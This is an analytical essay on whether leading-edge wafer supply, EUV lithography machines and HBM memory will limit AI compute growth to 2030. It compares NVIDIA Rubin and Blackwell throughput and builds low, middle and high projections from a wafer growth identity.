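| Up to 100 | 2× | 2.8× | 1.7–2.1× |
| 200 | 4× | 5.6× | 3.3–4.1× |
| 300 | 5.4× | 7.6× | 4.5–5.6× |

Rubin's dense 4-bit peak is only 2.3 times the GB300's, and its bandwidth is 2.75 times as high. At ordinary speeds, the gain per GPU wafer is about what you would expect from the bandwidth increase. At 200 tokens per second, the gain is twice as large, because fast service requires small batches and Blackwell's output per GPU drops sooner than Rubin's as batches shrink.

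These numbers imply very low utilisation. At 300 tokens per second per user, Rubin produces 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt, or about 324 tokens per second per GPU. DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so generating one token and processing the eight prompt tokens that go with it takes about 0.67 trillion operations. Each GPU therefore performs about 0.2 petaFLOP/s, or 0.6% of its dense 4-bit peak.

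The ratios are provisional. Ibarra and colleagues had not verified CoreWeave's results, which came from an engineering sample without a network to other racks. DeepSeek R1 is an old model that few people still use, and a short exchange with it makes little use of Rubin's larger memory. Rubin's software is also immature, so the gap will probably widen.

Software can change output as much as a new chip does. According to Nutanix's *Measuring AI Performance Shifts to API*, GB300 systems achieved 2.77 times their original throughput per GPU on one reasoning benchmark after six months, almost entirely through better software. CoreWeave's own chart showed a tenfold gain per megawatt for Rubin over a GB200 rack at 150 tokens per second, but the GB200 rack was running 2025 software. A newer chip is also not always faster. On the model GLM 5.3, at 187 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis measured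 9,530 tokens per second per GPU for the GB200 and 8,232 for the GB300, even though the GB300's 4-bit peak is 50% higher.

NVIDIA has since reported a gain of up to 30-fold per megawatt over the GB300, at 160 tokens per second per user. The AgentX test replays recorded sessions of AI agents writing code with a newer DeepSeek model. Ratios like this depend heavily on the chosen speed, because the older system's output approaches zero near its maximum speed, where the ratio can become almost any size. A forecast of total output should use the speeds at which most customers buy tokens. Patel estimates that Anthropic could sell tokens from its Opus 4.6 model for a quarter or a fifth of the price by serving it at about half the speed. If price follows hardware use, slowing the model this much raises tokens per wafer by more than most chip generations do.

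### Why inference capacity can outgrow FLOP/s

Across the industry, useful work also seems to be growing faster than peak compute. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) found that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. The estimate applies Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to data on chip sales. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026).

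Both growth figures include the increase in the number of chips, so neither can be used as growth per wafer in the growth identity. Because both cover the same chips, dividing one by the other cancels out the extra wafers. The result is that inference capacity per unit of 8-bit compute rose 1.77-fold (4.6 ÷ 2.6). If 8-bit compute per wafer grew at the 1.45× a year found earlier for NVIDIA's chips, agentic inference per wafer would have grown about 2.6-fold (1.45 × 1.77). This estimate covers one year and is based on an index, and a different mix of tasks would give a different result.

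Better memory is one source of such gains. The H200 has the same logic die and peak rate as the H100, but its memory delivers 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. When memory bandwidth is the limit, the dies from one wafer can generate up to 43% more text in H200s than in H100s.

Bandwidth can't explain the whole gain, though. Per logic die, it rose by only 19% from the H100 to the B200, slightly less than FP8 speed did. The larger change was that NVIDIA linked 72 Blackwell GPUs closely enough to share one model, compared with 8 in a typical Hopper server. DeepSeek R1 takes up 671 GB at one byte per parameter. A large batch of users needs nearly all of it at every step, even though each token uses only a small part:

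| DeepSeek R1 in 8 bits | 8 H200s | 72 B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters stored per GPU, GB | 84 | 9 |
| Time to read them, milliseconds | 17.5 | 1.2 |
| Memory left for caches, GB per GPU | 57 | 171 |
| Memory left for caches, GB per logic die | 57 | 85 |

Reading the parameters alone limits a system of 8 H200s to 57 steps per second for each user. A system of 72 B200s reads them in a fifteenth of the time and has room for 50% more users per logic die. The H200 system has difficulty delivering 100 tokens per second per user, while the B200 system has plenty of time left at that speed to read the caches.

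An operator can spread a model over several Hopper servers, and DeepSeek itself used 160 GPUs, but the data then has to cross a slower network between servers. Patel puts transfer speeds at tens of terabytes per second or more within a chip, around 1 terabyte per second between chips in a rack, and around 0.1 between racks.

The gains from linking more GPUs diminish. Going from 72 linked GPUs to 144 would save at most another 0.6 milliseconds per step, and reading the caches would take as long as before. A forecaster who extends the 1.77-fold ratio for several years assumes a series of improvements as large as the move from servers to racks.

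### What the gains cost in memory

Rubin gets its bandwidth from eight HBM4 stacks per package. Each stack transfers 2,048 bits at a time, about 10 billion times a second, or 2.56 terabytes per second. Ordinary DDR5 memory along the same stretch of the chip's edge would provide 64 to 128 gigabytes per second, 20 to 40 times less. Connections to memory leave the die at its edge, and a denser process adds transistors to the interior without lengthening that edge, so more bandwidth has to come from faster or wider memory.

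HBM is made of DRAM chips, but it needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems needs 170,000 DRAM wafers, which works out to about three for every 3 nm wafer, or 0.43 per GPU.

The output of AI systems therefore has two wafer limits:

useful output = the smaller of (logic wafers × output per logic wafer) and (memory wafers × output per memory wafer)

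Suppose the industry has 550,000 logic wafers and 1.7 million memory wafers for AI, enough for 10 gigawatts on Patel's figures. A new chip doubles the useful work per logic wafer but also doubles the memory each logic wafer needs. If memory production grows by 20%, to 2.04 million wafers, there is enough memory for only 330,000 of the logic wafers. Output rises by 20%, and the other 220,000 logic wafers cannot be used for AI. Further gains per logic wafer would not help unless they also reduced the memory needed for each token.

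Memory also competes with logic for EUV machines. By Patel's count, a gigawatt of Rubin takes roughly 2 million EUV passes, 1.1 million of them for 3 nm wafers. If nearly all the rest are for memory, the new chip in the example would need 0.55 million passes for logic and 0.9 million for memory to do the same work, or 1.45 million in total. Doubling the work per logic wafer would then increase the work per EUV pass only 1.38-fold.

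Memory is already a large cost. Patel says it makes up half the cost of an accelerator and about 30% of the $600 billion that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. The 30% figure is rough because NVIDIA adds its own margin to the memory it resells. The HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, according to estimates by Micron that Epoch AI uses.

Memory makers built few factories while prices were low, and Patel does not expect significant new ones before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, the extra memory for AI has to come largely from the supply for phones and PCs, which still use more than half of all DRAM. Patel expects smartphone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027 as memory prices rise.

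Agents make the shortage worse because their sessions are long. In the *AgentX* benchmark (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), contexts can reach a million tokens or more, and over 95% of the input is already in the cache. Reusing the cache saves arithmetic but takes up memory. If the caches in the roofline example grew from 1 GB to 10 GB, the package could hold 18 users instead of 188, and its total output would fall from 14,400 tokens per second to 1,400. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI likewise expects long-context work to suffer most if demand for tokens keeps outgrowing supply.

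Some chips avoid HBM by keeping the model in SRAM on the logic die. Groq's LPU moves data at 150 terabytes per second this way, according to *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*. But SRAM takes up leading-edge silicon. At 34.6 million bits per square mm, a typical figure for the N3 family, the 100 GB model would cover about 23,000 square mm, roughly half the usable area of a wafer. The same model fills about a third of one Rubin package's HBM. SRAM chips may suit customers who pay for speed, but they ease the memory shortage at the expense of more leading-edge wafer area, which worsens the logic shortage.

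### Could 7 nm wafers fill the gap?

In an interview with Dylan Patel, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that if EUV machines limit new wafers, AI companies could go back to 7 nm, which manufacturers can produce with older lithography machines. In 16-bit arithmetic, an A100 does 312 teraFLOP/s and a Blackwell B100 does a little over 1,000, about three times as much. Part of that gain comes from better design, which a new 7 nm chip could also use. Dwarkesh Patel guessed that a 7 nm wafer might be worth half as much as a newer one. If 7 nm production is as large as 3 nm production, at perhaps 150,000 wafers a month, it might support another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

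Dylan Patel agreed that this could happen if compute became valuable enough, but thought it unlikely on a large scale. NVIDIA designed its newer chips for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, so 16-bit rates understate their progress. More importantly, large models run on many chips at once. Smaller transistors let each chip do more of the work, while a 7 nm system has to send more data over slower links. Patel says that Blackwell is about 20 times as fast as Hopper on DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens per second, although its FLOP/s are only two or three times as high. NVIDIA similarly reports that a GB300 rack runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as a server with H200s.

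The 20-fold gap shows that FLOP/s is a poor measure of a system, but it is weak evidence about 7 nm. Hopper and Blackwell both use processes in TSMC's N5 family, so the gap comes from networking, memory and software. Much of that could also work with 7 nm dies. Dylan Patel accepts this for packaging, but replies that whatever helps a 7 nm chip will usually help a 3 nm chip too. He also thinks some of Rubin's features are impossible on 7 nm.

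Even on raw FLOP/s, the case for 7 nm is weaker than Dwarkesh Patel suggested. A wafer of A100s provides 12.5 petaFLOP/s in BF16. A wafer of redesigned chips with the H100's speed per transistor might reach 27, a third of the 80 from a wafer of Rubins. If all 1.8 million 7 nm wafers a year went to AI, with half used for GPU dies as in a Rubin system, they would provide as much 16-bit compute as 7 to 15 gigawatts of Rubin. In FP8, the redesigned chips would match only about 7 gigawatts. The systems would also use much more electricity, since TSMC's claimed savings for N5 and N3E imply that the same circuit needs 2.2 times as much power on 7 nm as on N3E.

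The 7 nm node looks most promising for token generation. Two of the redesigned dies would together have an FP8 peak of about 2.7 petaFLOP/s, just short of the 2.9 needed in the roofline example with 188 users. If they could drive Rubin's memory at full speed, they would generate tokens almost as fast as Rubin does, though they would take 6.5 times as long to process a prompt. They would also need as much HBM as Rubin, so 7 nm wafers could add a useful amount of inference capacity if logic is scarce and memory is not, but almost none if HBM runs short first.

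## Projecting total compute under a wafer ceiling

Most of the growth in AI compute in 2025 came from using more wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the world made 2.5 million wafers at 3–5 nm in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, and that AI accelerators took 7.1% of them in 2024 and about 10% in 2025. New AI compute has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the growth identity leaves only a small factor for compute per wafer:

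1.53 (wafers) × 1.41 (AI share) × 1.16 (compute per wafer) = 2.5

A 16% gain per wafer is plausible for a year in which NVIDIA's customers were switching from Hopper to Blackwell, whose dies are 26% faster in FP8. The 53% growth in wafers will be hard to repeat. Dean mentions reports that TSMC's N5 and N3 lines had at times run at as little as 70% of capacity, so part of the growth probably came from using idle equipment, but by 2026 the N3 lines were full. AI's share of wafers also has an upper limit, and AI companies are much closer to it than one would infer from the 10% figure.

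### AI's share of leading-edge wafers

Estimates of AI's share run from 10% to 86%, mostly because analysts count different wafers and different chips:

| Estimate | Wafers counted | AI chips counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, made in 2025 | 3.8 million at 3–5 nm | Accelerators from four companies | about 10% |
| Epoch AI, for chips of 2025 | 3.2–3.5 million at 3–5 nm | Accelerators from four companies | about 12% |
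| Chiam and colleagues, 2026 | N3 only | Accelerators, host CPUs, network chips | just under 60% |
| Chiam and colleagues, 2027 | N3 only | Accelerators, host CPUs, network chips | 86% |

Epoch AI's 10% and 12% figures correspond to nearly the same number of wafers. Ten percent of 3.83 million is 383,000, and 12% of 3.2–3.5 million is 384,000 to 420,000. The 12% figure is a share of the wafers that TSMC and its rivals made between about September 2024 and August 2025, when total output was lower.

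AI's share of N3 wafers is high partly because accelerators are moving to N3 from the N5 family. Most accelerators still used N5 in 2025, when Apple probably took more N3 wafers than all four AI companies together. In 2026, NVIDIA, Google and Amazon all have major chips on N3. Phone makers are also moving to N2, which accounts for part of the rise in AI's N3 share to 86% in 2027. When Apple moves a phone chip from N3 to N2, AI's share of N3 goes up, but Apple still uses a leading-edge wafer.

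AI's share of all leading-edge wafers is an average across nodes, weighted by output. In the third quarter of 2026, N3 brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue, N5 28% and N2 8%, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. At $20,000 for an N3 wafer, $17,500 for N5 and an assumed $30,000 for N2, the mix of wafers is 47% N3, 45% N5 and 8% N2. If AI takes 60% of N3, 25% of N5 and almost none of N2, its overall share is:

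0.47 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.25 ≈ 40%

The 25% for N5 is a guess based on Chiam and colleagues' expectation that Blackwell, an N5-family chip, will outsell Rubin in 2026. If it were 15%, the overall share would be 35%, and if it were 35%, the overall share would be 44%.

A comparable figure for 2025 is 15–18%, because the CPUs and network chips in a Blackwell system add about 50% to the wafers its GPUs need. AI's share therefore at least doubled in a year. Together with more wafers and faster chips, that rise would normally make sales of AI compute grow faster than the 2.5-fold a year Epoch AI has measured. One possible reason they haven't is that some 2026 wafers won't reach customers as finished chips until 2027.

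TSMC expects to double its N2 output in 2027, and Patel thinks Apple will still take close to half of it. If N3 output grows by a fifth, N5 output stays level, and AI gets 86% of N3 and a quarter of both N5 and N2, AI's overall share will be about 54%. That share can then grow by a factor of 1.85 at most, and by less if phones and PCs still need some of the wafers. A rise from 55% to 70% by 2030 would add 8% a year to compute growth, compared with 41% in 2025.

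### Why the average wafer lags the newest node

Phone chips usually reach a new node first, and NVIDIA's flagships follow two or three years later:

| Node | Volume production | First NVIDIA flagship | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | 2018 | A100, 2020 | 2 years |
| N5 | 2020 | H100, 2022 | 2 years |
| N3 | 2023 | Rubin, 2026 | 3 years |

AI accelerators' lag behind phones in adopting new nodes is now shrinking. AMD uses N2 for the compute dies of its MI400 accelerators and is bringing out N2 chips at about the same time as Apple. Patel calls this a big risk, since problems with a new process could delay the product. He expects A16's first customer to be an AI company. Catching up with phones gives accelerators a one-time gain. TSMC's plans imply that transistor density grows 7% a year, so closing a gap of two or three years would raise density by 14% to 23%.

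TSMC plans a new node for data-centre chips only every two years, with A16 reaching volume production around 2027 and A12 in 2029. A finished wafer takes months to become a saleable accelerator, and a new chip takes a year or more to replace the old one in the product mix. Most accelerators sold in 2030 will therefore use A16 or an older node. A projection to 2030 can include the gain from N3 to A16 but very little of the gain from A12.

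The average wafer also lags because companies keep making their older chips. NVIDIA had not recognised any Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Patel expects Rubin to reach very high volume only in 2027. In this example, Blackwell provides 100 petaFLOP/s per wafer in FP8 and Rubin 350, and the mix is an assumption:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
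| Rubin's share of NVIDIA's GPU wafers | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| Average FP8 petaFLOP/s per wafer | 150 | 275 | 350 |
| Growth over the previous year | | 1.83× | 1.27× |

The average keeps growing in 2028 even though the newest chip is no faster than the previous year's. Using Rubin's 350 for 2027 would overstate that year's compute by 27% and hide the later growth.

Growth could therefore stay high in 2027. On these assumptions, wafer output grows by a factor of 1.17, AI's share by 1.35 and compute per wafer by 1.83, for a combined factor of 2.9. That is probably too high for the whole industry, because other companies have no chip that improves as much as Rubin does in FP8, and memory makers may not have enough HBM for all those dies. A strong 2027 would not be evidence against a later slowdown, because all three increases will be harder to repeat.

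### The AI 2027 forecast after 20 months

Dean wrote the compute forecast of April 2025 as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It multiplies the performance of the average chip per unit of area by the total die area:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Die area made, millions of H100-sized dies | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
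| **New compute, millions of H100-equivalents** | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Total at year end, millions | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

Dean's projected totals look accurate so far. Dean projected 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Dean also projected that new compute would grow 2.2-fold to 2.4-fold a year, slightly below the 2.5-fold that Epoch AI has since measured.

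Dean's prediction for Rubin was less accurate. He expected 6 petaFLOP/s in FP16, and NVIDIA's dense 16-bit rating is 4. (Patel's figure of about 5, from a March 2026 interview, was also too high.) Dean started from the B200's 2.5 petaFLOP/s and multiplied by 1.2 for a larger die, 1.7 for the move from N4 to N3 and 1.1 for other improvements, then rounded up. The 1.7 factor alone would have given 4.25. NVIDIA could not make the dies 20% larger because they were already near the reticle limit.

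The forecast was too low for 8-bit arithmetic and too high for 16-bit. Dean defines an H100-equivalent by total processing performance, and by that measure a Rubin package equals 8.8 H100s instead of the predicted 6. The gain per die since the H100 is 4.4-fold, while Dean expected 2.5-fold. Chip efficiency was forecast to grow 1.35× a year, but since the H100 it has grown 1.45× a year for 8-bit work and 1.19× for 16-bit work.

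Dean's largest mistake so far concerns wafer supply. Dean thought wafer production was very unlikely to limit AI chips before 2028, and expected AI to use no more than about 40% of N5 and N3 capacity by 2027. By the estimate above, AI reached roughly that share in 2026. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described N3 capacity as one of the biggest constraints on AI, if not the biggest.

Dean assumed that AI chip production would grow 1.25× a year once wafers become the limit. This is reasonable for a while. If wafer output grows 15% a year, AI's share of it has to rise by nearly 9% a year to make up the difference. Starting from 55%, that share would reach 100% after about seven years. AI chip production could then grow only as fast as wafer output, at 1.15× a year. With chip efficiency growing 1.35× a year, growth in total compute would fall from 1.7× to 1.55× a year.

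### Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts

Patel's estimate for 2030 starts from ASML's machines. Chip makers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. Patel expected ASML to deliver 70 more that year, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030, for a total of roughly 700. A gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 2 million EUV passes, and one machine makes about 590,000 passes a year, so each gigawatt occupies three and a half machines:

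700 machines ÷ 3.5 machines per gigawatt = 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year

Two hundred gigawatts of Rubin systems would be 80 million GPUs, or about 700 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which over a year would be about a quarter of those 200 gigawatts.

The method gives a sensible answer for 2026. With 300 machines, the ceiling is 86 gigawatts. Patel counts about 20 gigawatts of new capacity in the United States that year, and Epoch AI finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone there. Together, these figures suggest about 28 gigawatts worldwide. AI would be using about a third of the machines' time, not far from its 40% share of leading-edge logic wafers.

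Going from 28 gigawatts to 200 in four years requires growth of 1.6× a year. An increase in the number of EUV machines accounts for a factor of 2.3, and giving AI every EUV machine in the world accounts for the other factor of 3. Patel says AI won't get every machine. If it gets 70% of the machines' time, the ceiling is 140 gigawatts.

The number of machines may be too low. ASML put its 2026 capacity at around 65 machines, slightly below Patel's figure, but it plans 30% more for 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028. That would bring capacity to about 110 in 2028, more than Patel expected for 2030. In October ASML said it was considering further expansion, according to Evertiq. If deliveries stay at 110 a year after 2028, the total in 2030 is about 750 machines. If they keep growing 30% a year, the total is about 860, which raises the ceiling to almost 250 gigawatts.

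Those are year-end totals, however, and machines that arrive during 2030 can't work for the whole year. ASML takes each one apart for shipping, and reassembling and testing it at the chipmaker's factory takes many months. On Patel's delivery schedule, an average of about 655 machines are in place during 2030, enough for 187 gigawatts.

Patel also ignores improvements to the machines. ASML is raising the power of the light source from 500 watts to 1,000, which lets a machine expose more wafers per hour.

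### The ceiling in FLOP/s

Holding the number of machines per gigawatt fixed means assuming that a wafer made in 2030 will draw as much power as a wafer of Rubins, not that it will do the same amount of computing. If efficiency and watts per die each grow 14% a year for three years, the low end of their range from the A100 to Rubin, each will rise by a factor of 1.48. The same wafers would then draw 296 gigawatts and do 2.2 times as much computing, equivalent to 440 gigawatts of Rubin systems.

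Newer nodes may also need more EUV passes per wafer. Patel counts 20 for a 3 nm wafer. If A16 hypothetically needed 25, the passes for logic would rise from 1.1 million to about 1.4 million for the same number of wafers. The other 0.9 million passes, most of them for memory, would stay the same, so the total would grow by only 14% and the ceiling would have to be divided by 1.14. The count can also fall between versions of a node. N3E has far fewer EUV layers than the original N3, according to Chiam and colleagues.

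Memory has a larger effect. If each FLOP/s needs as much memory as it does in Rubin, the chips of 2030 need 2.2 times as many memory wafers for every logic wafer. The computing power of one Rubin gigawatt would then take 0.625 million passes for logic (1.1 × 1.25 ÷ 2.2) and still 0.9 million for everything else:

| Assumptions for 2030 | New AI compute a year, in gigawatts of Rubin |
|---|---|
| Patel's ceiling | 200 |
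| 2.2 times the compute per logic wafer | 440 |
| Also 25 EUV passes per logic wafer | 390 |
| Also memory in proportion to compute | 260 |

If memory grows in proportion to compute, a 2.2-fold improvement in logic raises the ceiling by only 30%. The true ceiling is probably between 260 and 390, since memory makers will also fit more bits on each wafer and customers can accept less memory per FLOP/s. All four rows assume that AI gets the whole supply of machines. If it gets 70%, the range is roughly 180 to 270.

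Until about 2028, factory space limits logic wafer output more than the supply of machines does. A factory takes two to three years to build, and Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to lack room for enough N3 equipment until 2028. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of TSMC's October earnings call, reports that the company has nearly 25 construction projects under way. Its second Arizona factory should start N3 production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional N3 factory in Tainan should follow in the first half of 2028.

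### Three cases for 2027 to 2030

The cases below apply the growth identity to the three years from 2027 to 2030:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in leading-edge wafers, per year | 1.12× | 1.20× | 1.30× |
| AI share in 2030, up from 55% in 2027 | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| Growth in compute per average AI wafer, per year | 1.19× | 1.30× | 1.45× |
| **New AI compute in 2030 (2027 = 1)** | 2.6 | 4.8 | 10.4 |
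| **Growth in new AI compute, per year** | 1.4× | 1.7× | 2.2× |

In the middle case, for example, 1.2³ × (70 ÷ 55) × 1.3³ = 4.8, and the cube root of 4.8 is 1.7.

On Patel's delivery schedule, the number of EUV machines grows 18% a year from 2027 to 2030. It grows 21% a year with ASML's planned increases, and 27% if deliveries keep rising 30% a year. The low case for wafer growth combines Patel's schedule with a 5% annual fall in logic wafers per machine, either because new nodes need more passes or because memory production takes up more of the machines' time. The middle case assumes that faster machines roughly offset such losses, and the high case assumes that they slightly more than offset them. TSMC's spending is consistent with the middle or high case. The company plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, and analysts' forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs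 at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. However, newer factories cost more per wafer, so output will grow more slowly than spending.

*AI share.* In the low case, phone and PC makers outbid AI companies and keep most of the wafers they still have. Patel expects Apple's share of N2 and A16 to fall drastically after 2027, which points to the middle case or higher.

The low figure for compute per wafer, 1.19×, is the 16-bit trend from the H100 to Rubin, and the high figure, 1.45×, is the 8-bit trend over the same years. The middle figure corresponds to 14% annual growth in both efficiency and watts per die. Part of that growth is already on the way, because replacing the last Blackwell wafers with Rubin wafers adds 27% in the example above, or 8% a year over three years.

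In all three cases, total compute grows more slowly than the 2.5× a year Epoch AI has measured since 2024. The middle case happens to match the 1.7× a year that Dean's assumptions give once wafers are the limit, but it assumes faster growth in wafer production (1.3× a year instead of 1.25×) and slower growth in compute per wafer.

Comparing the cases with growth in total capacity takes one more step. *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of an earlier Epoch AI analysis, gives growth of 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. This counts all the AI chips that companies have bought, old and new. If new compute grows 2.5× a year up to 2027 and nobody retires any chips, the total at the end of 2027 is 1.67 times that year's additions. Adding the next three years gives:

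| | Low | Middle | High | At 3.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total AI compute at the end of 2030 (end of 2027 = 1) | 4.5 | 6.6 | 11.4 | 36 |
| Growth per year | 1.65× | 1.9× | 2.25× | 3.3× |

Extending the 3.3× trend to 2030 gives five times as much compute as the middle case and three times as much as the high case. Growth in total compute also slows later than growth in new compute. In the middle case, the total still grows 1.9× a year while new compute grows only 1.7×, because there are few older chips compared with new ones.

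To find the most important input, change one at a time and leave the others at their middle values:

| Input | New compute in 2030 with the low value | With the high value | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of wafers | 4.1 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Growth in wafers | 3.9 | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Growth in compute per wafer | 3.7 | 6.7 | 1.8 |

Compute per wafer matters most, and the table understates its importance because it leaves out changes of number format. From the H100 to Rubin, speed in each chip's shortest format grew 1.72× a year. If developers kept moving to shorter formats at that pace, new compute in 2030 would be 11 times the 2027 level, even with middle values for wafers and AI share. That is unlikely, since formats below 4 bits offer much smaller gains. But projections from the 4-bit and 16-bit trends will still differ by a factor of three, even if they make the same assumptions about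 factories and machines.

AI's share roughly triples between 2025 and 2027, more than either of the other inputs can contribute over those two years. It looks unimportant in these cases only because they start in 2027. A forecast that starts in 2025 and extends this growth rate past 2027 will be badly wrong.

None of the cases includes a war or blockade around Taiwan. Patel thinks losing TSMC's Taiwanese factories would cut additions to perhaps 10 or 20 gigawatts a year, with Intel and Samsung making the chips.

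### Could AI design better chips in time?

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development: better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. Of these, only better chip technology would raise compute per wafer. Greater production would raise the number of wafers, but it would first require new factories and lithography machines.

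When EUV machines are scarce, redesigning chips to get more compute from each wafer is very valuable. Doubling the compute of every AI wafer in 2030 would add as much compute as a second set of 700 EUV machines. At $300 million to $400 million each, those machines would cost $210 billion to $280 billion, and ASML would need seven years to build them at 100 a year. A redesign avoids that wait because the new chip can run on the same production line once it has a new set of masks.

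It still has to go through the rest of the process, and AI can't shorten every stage equally. Patel says that chips take more than a year to design. The later stages take time too, and NVIDIA had still recognised no Rubin sales six months after the launch. In the following illustration, AI cuts the design time by two-thirds. Only the four months from wafer to sale come from Epoch AI's data, and the other durations are assumptions:

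| Stage | Today, months | With AI, months |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | 18 | 6 |
| Making first samples, testing and correcting them | 9 | 9 |
| From production wafer to sale | 4 | 4 |
| Growing to most of the company's wafers | 12 | 12 |
| **Total** | 43 | 31 |

A project that starts in January 2028 would reach most of the company's wafers in August 2030 instead of August 2031. If the new design doubled compute per wafer and 40% of the AI wafers made in 2030 used it, average compute per wafer that year would be 1.4 times as high. In the middle case, growth in new compute would rise from 1.7× to 1.9× a year. If the project started a year earlier and all wafers made in 2030 used the new design, growth would rise to 2.1×. The starting date therefore matters about as much as the quality of the design, and AI tools that become good enough in 2029 will add almost no compute in 2030.

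Smaller revisions can be quicker. Blackwell Ultra followed the B200 by about a year and was 50% faster in dense 4-bit arithmetic. AI could help companies bring out such revisions more often, or design separate chips for training, prompt processing and text generation. Dean expected leading AI companies to automate the design of specialised chips in 2027, but forecast only a small effect, with the average chip's efficiency rising from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, or by 9%. Dean expected little improvement because efficiency gains were getting harder to find and AI companies would use most of their automated research for other things.

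The 9% seems about right for 2027, given the delays, but too cautious for 2030. Further gains depend on how many good designs are left to find. Shorter number formats, sparsity and specialisation might together give a 2.2- to 3.5-fold gain, and Dally estimated a tenfold gain in efficiency. If AI helped engineers get a threefold gain into production within three years, compute per wafer would grow 1.44× a year from design alone. Growth would then slow again unless AI also found ideas that human designers had missed.

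AI could also improve the manufacturing process, but that would take longer. TSMC plans trial production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028, so engineers have already settled much of the technology that will reach AI chips by 2030. Software is the quickest route because it needs no new wafers. The GB300's throughput nearly tripled in six months, almost entirely because of better code. For the next few years, AI that is good at engineering will probably add more useful work per wafer by rewriting the software for existing chips than by designing new ones.
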